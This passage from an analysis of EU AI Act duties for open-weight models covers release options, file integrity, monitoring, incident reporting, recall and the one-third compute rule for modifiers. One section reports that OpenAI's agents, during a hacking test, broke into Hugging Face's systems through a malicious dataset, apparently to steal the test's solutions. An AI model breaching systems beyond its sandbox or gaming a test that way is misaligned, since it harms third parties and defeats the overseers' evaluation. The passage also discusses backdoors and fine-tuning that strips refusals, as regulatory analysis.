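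It is also doubtful that the reduction will last. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows a model's main run. The cuts presumably affected only this later stage, while O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start. Their evidence that the effect lasts may not apply to a model whose original training included the material. Moonshot's scores are for the models as it trained them, so they do not measure how much skill an attacker could restore.

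Kimi K3 shows why an assessment needs a safety margin. Its weights are public, and Moonshot's own further training raised its score on the hacking test from 33.3% to 90.5%. An assessment based only on its score at release would have greatly underestimated what people could build from it. Few criminals could afford that much training, but a rival company or a state might.

### Options between closed and open

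A developer whose model fails the test for open release does not have to keep it closed permanently. Measure 5.1 lists some alternatives as safeguards, including access for vetted users and withholding the weights at first.

A developer can offer the model through its own servers first and publish the weights later. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. During the delay, the developer can watch for misuse while it can still intervene, and software companies can use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers have unrestricted copies. Twelve days is too short for most of that work, and several months would be more useful. A longer delay costs more because the developer has to keep the weights secure until it publishes them.

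During a delay, the developer also sees only how customers use the model with its safeguards in place, so a delay cannot replace tests of fine-tuned versions. The delay is most useful if the developer decides beforehand which findings would cancel the publication. It could use the conditions it must list in the Model Report for this purpose.

The developer can also publish a weaker version and keep the stronger one closed. Anyone can then study the published model, adapt it and run it privately, and the developer can choose a version well below its limit. But legitimate users may need the missing abilities. A hospital's security team has to understand attacks to test its own network, and a vaccine researcher has to know how viruses spread.

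Vetted access can meet some of those needs. The developer gives selected researchers or companies the weights, or lets them work with an unrestricted version on its own machines. They can examine the model in depth, and the developer can reject doubtful applicants. However, each copy of the weights it shares also has to be protected, as the LLaMA leak showed. The developer also chooses who examines its model, which may exclude its critics and firms too small to have a reputation.

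A developer can combine these options. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could filter its training data and give trusted users a separate database of the knowledge it removed. A company could likewise publish a filtered model and offer the database only to vetted biologists through its own service.

The best choice depends on where the danger comes from. Filtering the training data suits biology, where much of the risk lies in specialised knowledge. Delaying release is more useful against hacking, because defenders can use the time to fix their software. If the danger comes from the model's general ability, neither may be enough, and the safest way to share the model is to give access only to vetted users.

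### Whether the test amounts to a ban

A publisher of open weights could object that the strongest models will never qualify for publication. These models have dangerous abilities, the Code requires safeguards that withstand fine-tuning, and nobody has demonstrated reliable safeguards of that kind for frontier models. If that is right, Measure 4.2 in practice prohibits publishing these models, and a voluntary code has removed a freedom that the Act left in place.

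The evidence partly supports this objection, especially for hacking. A developer can remove documents about biological viruses from the training data and leave most of a model's other abilities intact. Hacking depends much more on general skill at programming and finishing long tasks, which is what customers pay for. This would explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro still solved 81% of Moonshot's tasks after the cuts. Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued, even small open models might reach High capability, and that safe releases would then probably need new methods.

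But the Code requires acceptable risk, so an open model does not always need safeguards that last. For example, gpt-oss met OpenAI's own risk limit even though fine-tuning could remove its refusals. A model can also be classed as systemic-risk because of its training compute and still be unable to give a novice much help with a weapon. Its developer can publish it after showing this with a suitable margin.

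The answer can also change. A model that is too dangerous to publish today may become acceptable once companies have fixed the software flaws it can find, or once laboratories that make DNA to order screen their customers better. A developer could then reassess the model and release it. The test applies to closed models too, and a signatory may not sell access to one if the risk remains unacceptable even with its filters.

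The objection is nevertheless correct for some models. If a model could help many people carry out a catastrophic attack, and no safeguard would survive fine-tuning, a signatory may not publish it. This prohibition depends on evidence of danger, so it is much narrower than a ban on open weights. It follows from the Act as well as the Code, because the Article 55 duty to mitigate systemic risks also covers open releases.

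The decision is harder when nobody can measure the risk well. The Code's recitals endorse the precautionary principle, and a wide safety margin works against publication whenever the tests are poor. A developer might have to withhold a harmless model because it cannot prove the model is harmless, which would burden researchers and small companies. Better tests would reduce that burden, and open-weight developers have the strongest reason to pay for them.

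## Duties that remain after the weights are public

A signatory of the Code that publishes a model's weights no longer has to keep them secret, but most of its other duties continue. It must still secure anything it has not published, such as a version without safeguards or a stronger model in the same family, unless the comparison exemption applies.

| Duty under the Code | Published model | Stronger model that stays private |
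|---|---|---|
| Security measures | End on publication | Continue |
| Safety measures | Continue | Continue |
| Monitoring | Continues until the model leaves the market | Starts if the model reaches the market |
| Model Report | Needs updates | Due if the model reaches the market |
| Serious incidents | Need reporting | Need reporting, including theft of the weights |

A provider outside the Code still has to follow Article 55(1), which requires it to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadlines.

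### The provider's own service

Many publishers of open weights also run the model on their own servers for paying customers. An intruder could replace the weights on those servers with a tampered copy, switch off the filters or read customers' conversations, even though nobody needs to break in to get the weights.

Commitment 6 of the Code no longer applies to the published model, so on its wording a signatory owes no special security for this service. The Act requires more, because Article 55(1)(d), as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, also covers the model's physical infrastructure and has no end date. An argument by the provider that the infrastructure matters only because it holds secret weights would be weak for a service with millions of users, because someone who controls its servers can harm them all at once.

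In addition, Commitment 5 of the Code, on safety measures, applies throughout the model's lifecycle, so it continues after the weights are published. If a provider relies on filters to keep its hosted service safe, those filters must withstand attack, including attempts by intruders to switch them off.

The provider should therefore keep protecting the service. It still needs to control who can change the running model, check that the model matches the published files and detect intruders, but it no longer needs to encrypt the published weights or limit how fast they can be copied off its systems. If other companies do all the hosting, the provider has no servers of its own to protect, and Article 55 does not transfer the provider's duty to the hosts.

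### Protecting files that anyone can download

Attackers can still tamper with public files. They could distribute a copy with a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger, or hide malware in the files that come with the weights. Neither the Act nor the Code lists measures against this. However, the European Commission's text of Recital 115 mentions cyberattacks and unauthorised access, and taking over a provider's publishing account to swap the files involves both. The precautions are inexpensive, so a provider has little reason to argue about whether they are compulsory.

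The simplest way to check a copy of the weights for tampering is with a checksum, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing even one weight produces a different checksum, so users can compare their copy's checksum with the one the provider published. This fails if an attacker controls the download page and replaces the checksum along with the file. A digital signature solves that problem, because the provider makes it with a secret key that it can store elsewhere, and users check it with a matching public key. A one-terabyte model usually consists of many files, so the provider can sign a single list of all their checksums.

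A signature shows who released a file, but the file may still be unsafe, for example if an insider planted a backdoor before the provider signed it. Compressed or fine-tuned copies have different checksums from the original, so the original signature does not cover them. The provider should therefore sign its own compressed versions, so that users have less reason to rely on copies made by strangers.

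Some file formats can run code when a user opens them. trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* lists model files and chat templates, which arrange a conversation for the model, among the places where this can happen. Python's pickle format, common in older model files, has this weakness. The safetensors format avoids it by storing only the weights and a description of them.

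A safe file format does not protect users who follow dangerous instructions. In 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer examined a malicious repository with instructions to run a script, loader.py, instead of loading the model in the usual way, according to AI Shield Daily (2026). A provider can help users spot such fakes by listing its official accounts on its website and warning about known bad copies.

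The provider needs to protect the publishing account with multi-factor authentication and let very few people change files. It should also replace its access tokens, the digital keys that programs use to log in, when staff leave or the host reports a break-in.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts many of the best-known open models, so anyone able to alter files there could reach many users. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems during a hacking test. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's summary of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions.

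The agents got in through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's servers process uploaded datasets automatically, and two flaws let the agents first read secrets from a server and then run code on it. From there they reached cloud credentials, several internal clusters and source-control systems, which store the company's software code.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. It was firmer about the company's software packages, which it described as "verified clean". Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The summary quoted by Schneier on Security states that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to the test, and that no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected.

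This is reassuring, but it comes from the company that suffered the break-in. Dubach (2026) points out that the agents may have had write access even though no unauthorised software change shipped. The agents were looking for test answers, and an attacker who wanted to plant a backdoor would have had more reason to alter the weights. A provider with a signed list of checksums could have checked the hosted files against it to find out whether its own models had been altered.

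### Monitoring a model without access to its users

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to monitor a model once it is on the market, so that they notice if its risks become unacceptable. They have to do this without usage logs for copies that run on other people's computers.

In its own investigation of the attack, Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the malicious code it submitted. It then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept all the attack data and stolen credentials in-house. Z.ai could not have observed this use, or a criminal using the model in the same way.

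The Code lists eleven examples of monitoring methods. Signatories have to take them into account but need not use them all. Those that work best for open weights are:

- searching public forums, social media, code repositories and known malware for signs of the model;
- offering anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and rewards for finding flaws;
- supporting outside research and community evaluations;
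- collecting reports of people who break the terms of use, and of any harm that follows.

Modified versions of the model may be the most useful evidence a provider can find after release. If someone posts a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests or is better at hacking, the provider can download it and measure the danger directly. Forum posts are weaker evidence because people exaggerate and skilled criminals rarely publish their methods.

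If the provider also runs the model in its own products, Measure 3.5 requires it to monitor those products too. This monitoring will underestimate misuse, because anyone planning a crime has good reason to use a private copy of the model.

Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to its counterpart with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights counts as access only to the published version, so a developer with an unpublished version that does not refuse requests must arrange access to it separately. This duty does not apply to a model that passes the Appendix 2 test for the risk in question.

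It is unclear when a provider can stop monitoring an open model. The Code defines monitoring as lasting until "the retirement of the model from being made available on the market". The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Other companies may still be doing that after the provider deletes its download page and declares the model retired. The better reading is that monitoring continues while businesses still offer the model, although it can become lighter as newer models replace the old one.

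### Keeping the Model Report current

A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for acceptable risk no longer holds. Examples include a serious incident or near miss, a major change in how people use the model, and new test methods that cast doubt on the original results. For an open model, a new fine-tuning method or better tools could require an update, even if the provider has not changed the weights.

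The signatory must then repeat the full risk assessment, except for any earlier work that is still valid. It must complete the update within a reasonable time and normally give the AI Office access to it within five business days of final approval by the signatory.

The provider must also update the AI Office at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market. This does not apply if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, for example through access to tools) have not changed. New tools can change what an open model can do even when its weights stay the same, so the provider has to check for such changes before relying on the exception.

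The signatory in the earlier example, which publishes its weights on 27 July 2027, would have to make its first six-monthly update by 27 January 2028, review its framework by 27 July 2028, and keep its technical documentation until at least 27 July 2037.

### Reporting harm

The Code sets deadlines for the first report on a serious incident to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. These deadlines depend on the consequences of the model's direct or indirect involvement.

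| Result | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Each period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough. The Code uses "business days" for other deadlines but only "days" here, so weekends presumably count.

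Downloading public weights is not theft, since the Code's definition covers only the removal of weights from secure storage by the model itself or someone without authorisation. Theft of an unpublished version remains reportable. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment, but not cybersecurity breaches as such. The Act's definitions prevail over the Code's, so a signatory might argue that a theft is not a serious incident if it has not yet caused any of these harms. Relying on that argument would be risky because the Code expressly sets a five-day reporting deadline.

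Suppose criminals break into a hospital's network, and on Monday 4 October 2027 a security firm tells a model's developer that it found the model on a server the criminals used. The developer's first report is due by Saturday 9 October, or by 6 October if the attack also caused serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The report must cover the harm, the chain of events and the model's role, as far as the developer knows them.

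#### What the provider can find out

In this example, identifying the model is easier because investigators have the server. If the checksums of its files match the published list, investigators can tell which model it is. If the criminals fine-tuned the weights, the checksums will differ, but comparing the weights themselves may still show which model they came from.

Investigators without access to the server running the model may see only the commands the attacker ran. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events but at first could not tell whether the agents used a hosted model or an open one. OpenAI had run the test itself and could later describe how its agents escaped. A publisher of open weights has no comparable records of what happens on other people's machines.

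The later reports should include a root-cause analysis with the inputs and outputs that led to the harm. The developer can get those inputs and outputs only from the victim, the police or whoever seized the attacker's computer. The Code lets the developer record that information is missing, so it still has to file its first report on time.

Because the reporting deadlines depend on what a provider knows, it might prefer not to look for incidents. Measure 9.1 limits this by requiring providers to review sources such as police and media reports, research papers and incident databases. Providers must also support incident reporting by users and companies that build on the model.

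An update is due at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and the final report is due within 60 days after it is resolved. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the provider has adopted corrective measures that repair the harm "if possible" and that assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Reporting can therefore end even if someone could still misuse the model. For open weights, the corrective measures could include a public warning, a tool that detects the attack and changes to the next model.

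### Recalling downloaded weights

Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Measure 4.2 of the Code of Practice can require signatories to take the same steps without a request from the Commission.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawal aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available. Recall aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. If the same meanings apply to models, a provider can largely withdraw a model by closing its download page and asking other hosts to do the same, but it cannot completely recall it.

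| Where the model is | What the provider can do |
|---|---|
| Its own hosted service | Switch it off |
| Its official download page | Stop new downloads |
| Copies on other large platforms | Ask the platforms to remove them |
| Products built by other companies | Ask the companies to replace the model |
| Private drives and file-sharing networks | Publish a warning |

Article 93 is directed at providers, so a request under it does not bind a hosting company or a person who has the file. Changing the licence would not help much, because many open licences are irrevocable for copies already released. Copies also remain after the original page is deleted, as happened with Microsoft's WizardLM 2.

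Article 93 requires a recall to be "necessary and appropriate", and a provider could argue that a recall very unlikely to succeed does not meet that test. But the definition of a recall covers measures "aiming to achieve" the result, which suggests that a provider can comply by making a serious effort even if copies survive.

A recall would work much better against accidents than against crime. If a model has a flaw that makes it give dangerous medical advice, companies that use it will want to replace it, and a prompt recall could prevent most of the harm. The same is true of a tampered copy, since its users are the victims. But if the danger is that criminals use the model for hacking, a recall takes it away from law-abiding security teams while the criminals keep using it.

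Timing also limits the Commission's power. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives providers procedural rights from the EU's product-surveillance rules. In the meantime, people can keep downloading the weights unless the provider voluntarily suspends access.

The Commission can do far more if a developer offers a model through its own servers before publishing the weights, because a request to restrict the model at that stage could still keep them private. If the provider offers commitments during the dialogue to reduce systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding under Article 93(3). For a model that is already public, these could include closing the hosted service, paying for tools that detect misuse, or delaying the release of a stronger successor's weights.

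## When fine-tuning an open model brings duties of its own

Once a model's weights are public, other people can train them further. Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier is anyone who changes another provider's model without acting on that provider's behalf. Most modifiers have no duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. But a modifier who changes a model heavily enough becomes the provider of the new version and takes on a provider's duties, including the security duty if the original was a systemic-risk model.

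The Act does not specify how much someone must change a model before taking on duties of their own. Under Recital 97, a model can be modified or fine-tuned into a new one, and Recital 109 limits the resulting obligations to the modification. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, acknowledge that the Act could be read as exempting modifiers altogether, because Article 25, which shifts duties from one company to another, covers high-risk AI systems and not models. They reject that reading because it would let a company fine-tune a systemic-risk model on hate speech without anyone having to assess the new risks. The company would not be a provider, and the original provider would have had no part in the change.

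### The one-third rule

The European Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, a fallback threshold applies. It is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is any other general-purpose model. Neither figure is the general threshold, which comes first. The European Commission gives the two steps in the same order in the FAQ on its AI Act Service Desk site.

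The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) may have added to the confusion by proposing a fixed threshold of roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, above which a provider's own changes to a systemic-risk model would presumably create a distinct model. The final guidelines dropped that threshold, so the original provider can train its model further without limit and it still counts as the same model.

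The Commission does not appear to have revised the rule in 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but the Commission's own page gives 18 July 2025, so the later year is probably a mistake.

Because the compute test is only indicative, a modification that uses little compute could still make someone a provider if it changed the model significantly. The European Commission leaves less room for this in its general FAQ. It says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", which it equates with using more than a third of the original compute. A company below that threshold can therefore expect the Commission not to treat it as a provider, but has no guarantee.

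### What it takes to cross the line

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the line for its modifiers is about 1.27 × 10^25. Suppose a company fine-tunes all 405 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, it uses:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about 0.06% of the original compute. To exceed the threshold, the company would need to train on about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of the 15.6 trillion that Meta used.

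The difference in cost is just as large. In one of the guidelines' worked examples, an H100 chip runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that speed and an assumed price of $4 per chip per hour, the company's fine-tune costs about $55,000, while one large enough to cross the threshold would cost about $28 million.

When the original model's compute is unknown, the fallback usually lowers the amount of fine-tuning compute that triggers duties. The table compares Llama with GLM-5, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. Both developers have published their token counts, so the last two columns show what would happen if they had not.

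| Original model | Line if compute is known | Tokens needed | Line if compute is unknown | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.27 × 10^25 | 5.2 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.4 trillion |
| GLM-5 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 9.5 trillion | 3.3 × 10^22 | 140 billion |

If a company fine-tuning Llama didn't know how much compute was used to train the original, the compute threshold for taking on its own duties would fall to about a quarter of its usual level. For GLM-5, the threshold would fall by a factor of 68, and a company could cross it for about $75,000. The fallback threshold is lower in these cases because it is a third of the minimum compute at which a model normally enters its class, and most original models used more than that minimum. The fallback is higher than the true threshold only if the original used less compute than the minimum for its class, which might be the case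 for a model that the Commission designated.

Modifiers can often avoid the fallback by estimating the original model's training compute, since the guidelines refer them to the methods that providers use, with the same 30% margin of error. Anyone with open weights can count the parameters, but the number of training tokens may be secret. The European Commission lists computational resources in the documentation that providers prepare for the authorities, but not in the documentation for companies that build on the model. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), a guest post by compliance professionals, also warns that modifiers may find the test hard to apply without information from the original provider.

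#### Growing past 10^25 FLOP

A modifier can also turn a smaller model into a systemic-risk model, because a model's cumulative compute includes the compute used to train any weights its developer started from. Training GLM-5 took an estimated 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so adding 3.2 × 10^24 would bring it to the threshold of 10^25. That is 47% of the original compute, so the modifier would already be a provider under the one-third rule.

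The rule works less well for an original model just below the threshold. If the original used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, adding 1.1 × 10^24 would take the total past 10^25, but the addition is only 12% of the original compute. According to Hacker and Holweg, the consultation draft covered this case by also making a modifier a provider if the modification took the combined compute past 10^25. The final guidelines contain no such provision. For originals between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, the Commission would have to rely on the general test of significant change.

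The guidelines also do not explain how to treat successive modifications by different companies. If one company adds 20% to an open model and a second company adds another 20% to the result, the model has changed by more than a third, but neither company has exceeded the one-third threshold.

### Counting reinforcement learning, merging and distillation

If the original model is a systemic-risk model, the European Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities as training compute. For other original models, it counts only the compute that directly updates the parameters.

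#### Synthetic data

The compute used to generate private synthetic data counts, including for discarded samples, but it adds little in a typical fine-tune relative to the original training compute. Suppose the company modifying Llama has the model generate 100 billion tokens and then trains it on the best 10 billion. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generation uses 8.1 × 10^22 FLOP and training uses 2.4 × 10^22. The total is under 0.3% of the original training compute.

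The compute used to generate publicly accessible data does not count toward the total, because others may be unable to tell that data apart from other public data. A company close to the threshold could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data.

#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scoring method rates them, and training makes the highly rated answers more likely. The guidelines do not mention this technique by name. The compute for updating the parameters clearly counts, but the compute for training a separate reward model to score the answers does not.

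It is harder to decide whether to count the compute used to produce the answers. The answers closely resemble private synthetic data, so for a systemic-risk original it is sensible to count the compute for all of them, even those the developer discards. For a smaller model, the narrower definition suggests leaving that compute out. The choice matters more as developers spend a larger share of their compute on reinforcement learning.

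#### Merging

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, and needs almost no compute. Under the guidelines, the merged model's cumulative training compute includes the compute used to train all the merged weights. It is unclear whether that compute also counts as "used for the modification".

If the compute used to train the merged models counts toward the threshold, someone who merges two large, separately trained models could reach it in an afternoon. Otherwise, no merger is likely to reach it, even if the result is far more capable than either original. Counting that compute fits the Commission's general approach better, but the modifier should not count a shared base model twice. Merging ten fine-tunes of Llama, each trained on 10 billion tokens, would then add only about 0.6% to the original compute.

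#### Distillation

A developer that distils a stronger model does not have to count that model's training compute, but it has to count the compute used to generate the outputs if it keeps those outputs private.

If the developer trains its new model from scratch on those outputs, it is the provider of a new model, and the one-third rule does not apply because it has not modified anyone's weights. If it starts from an open model instead, the threshold is calculated from that open model's training compute. Hacker and Holweg would presume that a model distilled from one above a compute threshold has inherited its capabilities, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The guidelines contain no such presumption, although the Commission could still designate such a model as posing systemic risk.

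### Duties above the line

If the original is not a systemic-risk model, a modifier who passes the threshold for becoming a provider has fairly light duties. It must document the modification, including the new training data, and its copyright policy and public training summary need to cover only the data it used. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint a representative. Modifiers can also use the open-source exemptions.

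The duties are much heavier if the original is a systemic-risk model, because the European Commission then presumes that the new version is one too. The modifier must notify the Commission by the same deadline as any other provider, and must give its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate.

A company that becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model by fine-tuning an open one has all the duties in Article 55, including security. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* direct providers to submit their notifications, incident reports and other documents through EU SEND, a confidential platform.

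The modifier can contest the presumption in the same way as an original provider. Someone who modifies Llama 3.1 405B could argue, as Meta could, that the model is no longer near the frontier.

It is uncertain whether Recital 109 also limits these heavier duties to the modification. The guidelines apply the limit in detail to documentation, copyright and training data, but for systemic risk they simply require the modifier to comply. For evaluations, a modifier could reasonably reuse sound results for the original model and focus on what changed. A similar limit would make little sense for security, because someone who steals the new weights gets the whole model.

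The original provider may not have produced much for the modifier to reuse. Meta has until August 2027 to comply for Llama 3.1 405B, and Endal and colleagues find it unclear how modifiers should meet their duties when the original provider does not yet have to. A new version that another company puts on the market today is that company's own model, so Meta's extra time does not cover it, and the company would apparently have to comply before Meta does.

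#### Securing the new weights

A modifier that has signed the Code must protect the new weights until it releases or securely deletes them, unless the comparison exemption applies. The original model is an obvious one to compare against. A company that trains Llama heavily on translation might make it worse than the original at everything dangerous, and could then rely on the exemption. A company that trains it on programming will probably make it better at hacking and lose the exemption.

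A thief gains almost nothing from the modifier's first checkpoints, because they are nearly identical to a file anyone can download. This gives the modifier one advantage over a company that starts from scratch.

### Three modified versions of Llama 3.1 405B

#### A small company's fine-tune

A software company trains the model on 10 billion tokens of insurance documents and sells a chatbot based on it. This training uses 0.06% of the original training compute, so the company is very unlikely to be the provider of a new model. It does not have to notify the Commission or secure the weights under Article 55, whether or not it publishes them.

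Hacker and Holweg argue that a company should count as the provider of someone else's general-purpose model, with the duties that brings, merely because it puts its own name on the model. They draw an analogy with the rule for high-risk systems, but say the company could avoid this result by choosing a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT". The argument is weak, because the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed, and the guidelines do not treat rebranding as either.

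Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sold chatbots based on GPT-4 under a new name. The company concluded that it was not a model provider but decided to keep technical documentation anyway. The insurance company could similarly record the data and compute used for each training run. This would take little work and would show how far below the threshold it is.

#### A version kept private

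A bank trains the model on 6 trillion tokens, using about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 38% of the original compute. This exceeds the compute threshold for becoming a provider, but the bank becomes one only if it also places the model on the market.

A model can count as placed on the market even if its weights stay private and it is only used internally. For example, a bank that uses the model to decide who gets a loan in the EU is covered because those decisions affect people's rights.

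The security duty is most demanding in this case. Publishing the weights would end the duty, but the bank has no date for doing so, so it must protect them until it securely deletes them or an open model surpasses the bank's model. Anyone can download the original Llama, so a thief who attacked the bank would be after whatever the extra training had added.

If the bank trained the model through another company's fine-tuning service, the guidelines require a case-by-case assessment of who made the modification. Control over the weights may be an important factor. The bank and the other company should agree in their contract who holds the new weights and who protects them.

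#### A version published again

A start-up carries out the same training but plans to publish the result. At the speed assumed above, the run takes about 43 days on 8,000 H100 chips. If testing takes another two months, the start-up has to protect the weights for about 100 days, assuming the duty begins with training.

The start-up also has to decide for itself whether the risks are acceptable. It cannot rely only on Meta's decision to publish the original in 2024, because the start-up has added new capabilities. After publishing its version, it has the same continuing duties as any other provider of a systemic-risk model.

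The insurance company could upload its fine-tune to the same website without taking on any of these duties. Visitors to the site might not be able to tell which of the two modified versions of Llama had a provider answerable to the AI Office.

### Cheap changes below the line

The main criticism of the rule is that compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. At the prices used above, $1 million buys about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.2% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss assumed a budget of at least $1 million and substantially raised the model's biology scores. Removing refusals alone can cost far less.

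A modifier may also make a model worse by accident. Hacker and Holweg cite research on emergent misalignment, in which a small amount of fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. They also point out that some modifications use no training compute. A company can change what a model does by rewriting its standing instructions or connecting it to a collection of documents.

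One proposal would keep the one-third threshold and add a "consequence scan", a structured check for major new risks. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or the scan found such a risk. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the scan, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not. Article 55 would apply only if the modifier changed a systemic risk.

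This would match duties to risk much better than compute does. But it would also require every modifier to run a scan, including many small companies with no experience of assessing such risks. The result would depend on the modifier's own judgement, and the modifier has the most to lose from becoming a provider.

According to its general FAQ, the European Commission set a high threshold so that the vast majority of developers could build on existing models without excessive regulation. It defined the threshold as a proportion of the original model's training compute because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute, and because it did not want to discourage people from modifying small models. It expected few modifiers to cross the threshold in 2025, but more to do so as modifications use more compute.

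The Commission's choice of threshold is easier to defend for published modifications than for private ones. A criminal who strips a model's safeguards will not notify the AI Office, whatever the threshold. If a hobbyist publishes an unrestricted version, a duty to secure its weights would end on the day of the upload. A lower threshold would therefore mainly burden people who obey the law, without keeping those weights secret.

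Suppose instead that a security company spends $1 million training an open model to break into networks, so that it can test its clients' defences, and keeps the new weights to itself. The result may be much better at hacking than any model available for download, and a thief would gain a great deal from it. Yet the company is so far below the threshold that it probably has no duty under Article 55 to protect the weights. The original provider cannot protect them either, because it doesn't have them.

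The Commission could use the general test of significant change to close this gap without new legislation. A large rise in hacking ability is a change in both capabilities and systemic risk, so the Commission could treat the company as a provider despite its low compute. That would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's own FAQ, and the company could fairly complain that it had relied on the one-third figure. It would be fairer for the Commission to announce in advance that certain changes to a systemic-risk model count as significant regardless of compute.

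### What the original provider has to foresee

The high threshold also affects the original provider. The European Commission shifts the systemic-risk duties to a modifier partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. The guidelines do not specify who is responsible for the risks of smaller modifications, but presumably the original provider should consider those risks in its own risk assessment, as far as they are foreseeable.

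This is a wide range for an open-weight model. For Llama 3.1 405B, it includes everything up to a $28 million training run. A provider can easily foresee that people will remove refusals, train the model on hacking or biology, and merge it with other versions. It is less obvious that the provider should predict what a well-funded company would do with $20 million, but it can't dismiss the possibility by citing the guidelines. A provider that tests its model as OpenAI tested gpt-oss may examine only the lower end of the range.

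Hacker and Holweg would generally not hold the original provider responsible for risks that arise solely from how someone else applies the model. They suggest testing the original and modified versions side by side. If the original does not show the harmful behaviour under standard conditions, the modification probably caused it. This test is easy to run on open-weight models because the original is available to everyone. But it can mislead when someone has removed a safeguard, since the original may already have had the dangerous ability, which the safeguard suppressed.

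Providers can also try to manage the uncertainty through their licences. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, suggests terms that restrict certain modifications, give the provider audit rights or make the modifier pay for fines that its breach causes. These terms suit commercial customers who sign a contract, but Orrick warns that they could cause problems for open-source models. Although a systemic-risk model has no open-source exemption to lose, its provider would still struggle to audit thousands of anonymous downloaders.

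### Other rules for small modifiers

A modifier below the threshold may still have duties because of the product it builds. If it builds a chatbot that interacts with people, the Act's transparency rules apply. If it adapts the model to screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, it may become the provider of a high-risk AI system. The EU has postponed the requirements for those systems, which include cybersecurity, until December 2027 at the earliest.

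A newer prohibition applies regardless of compute. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material since 2 December 2026. The ban extends to providers of general-purpose generative AI that do not implement reasonable safeguards. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open image model and offers the result as an app could therefore break the law after very little training. Because the ban concerns AI systems, it is less clear whether it covers someone who publishes only the weights.

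The guidelines also have no effect on liability under other EU laws, so staying below one-third is no defence if a modified model injures someone. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes a "manufacturer" under the revised Product Liability Directive and may have to pay for harm caused by defects. They would judge whether a modification is substantial by its risk as well as its compute, so a small fine-tune could be enough. A company that doesn't count as a manufacturer could still be liable under national law for carelessness. Either kind of liability gives a small modifier a financial reason to test its model, but neither requires it to keep the weights secret.

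## Whether protecting weights is pointless once similar models are open

Guarding a model's weights costs money and slows down research. If anyone can download a model that is nearly as good, it is fair to ask what the expense achieves. People who doubt that it achieves much tend to make several claims together:

- a thief gains nothing by stealing a model when an equally good one is free;
- open models catch up so fast that protection buys very little time;
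- security costs fall hardest on small developers and on those that publish their weights;
- open weights help defenders and keep power from collecting in a few companies.

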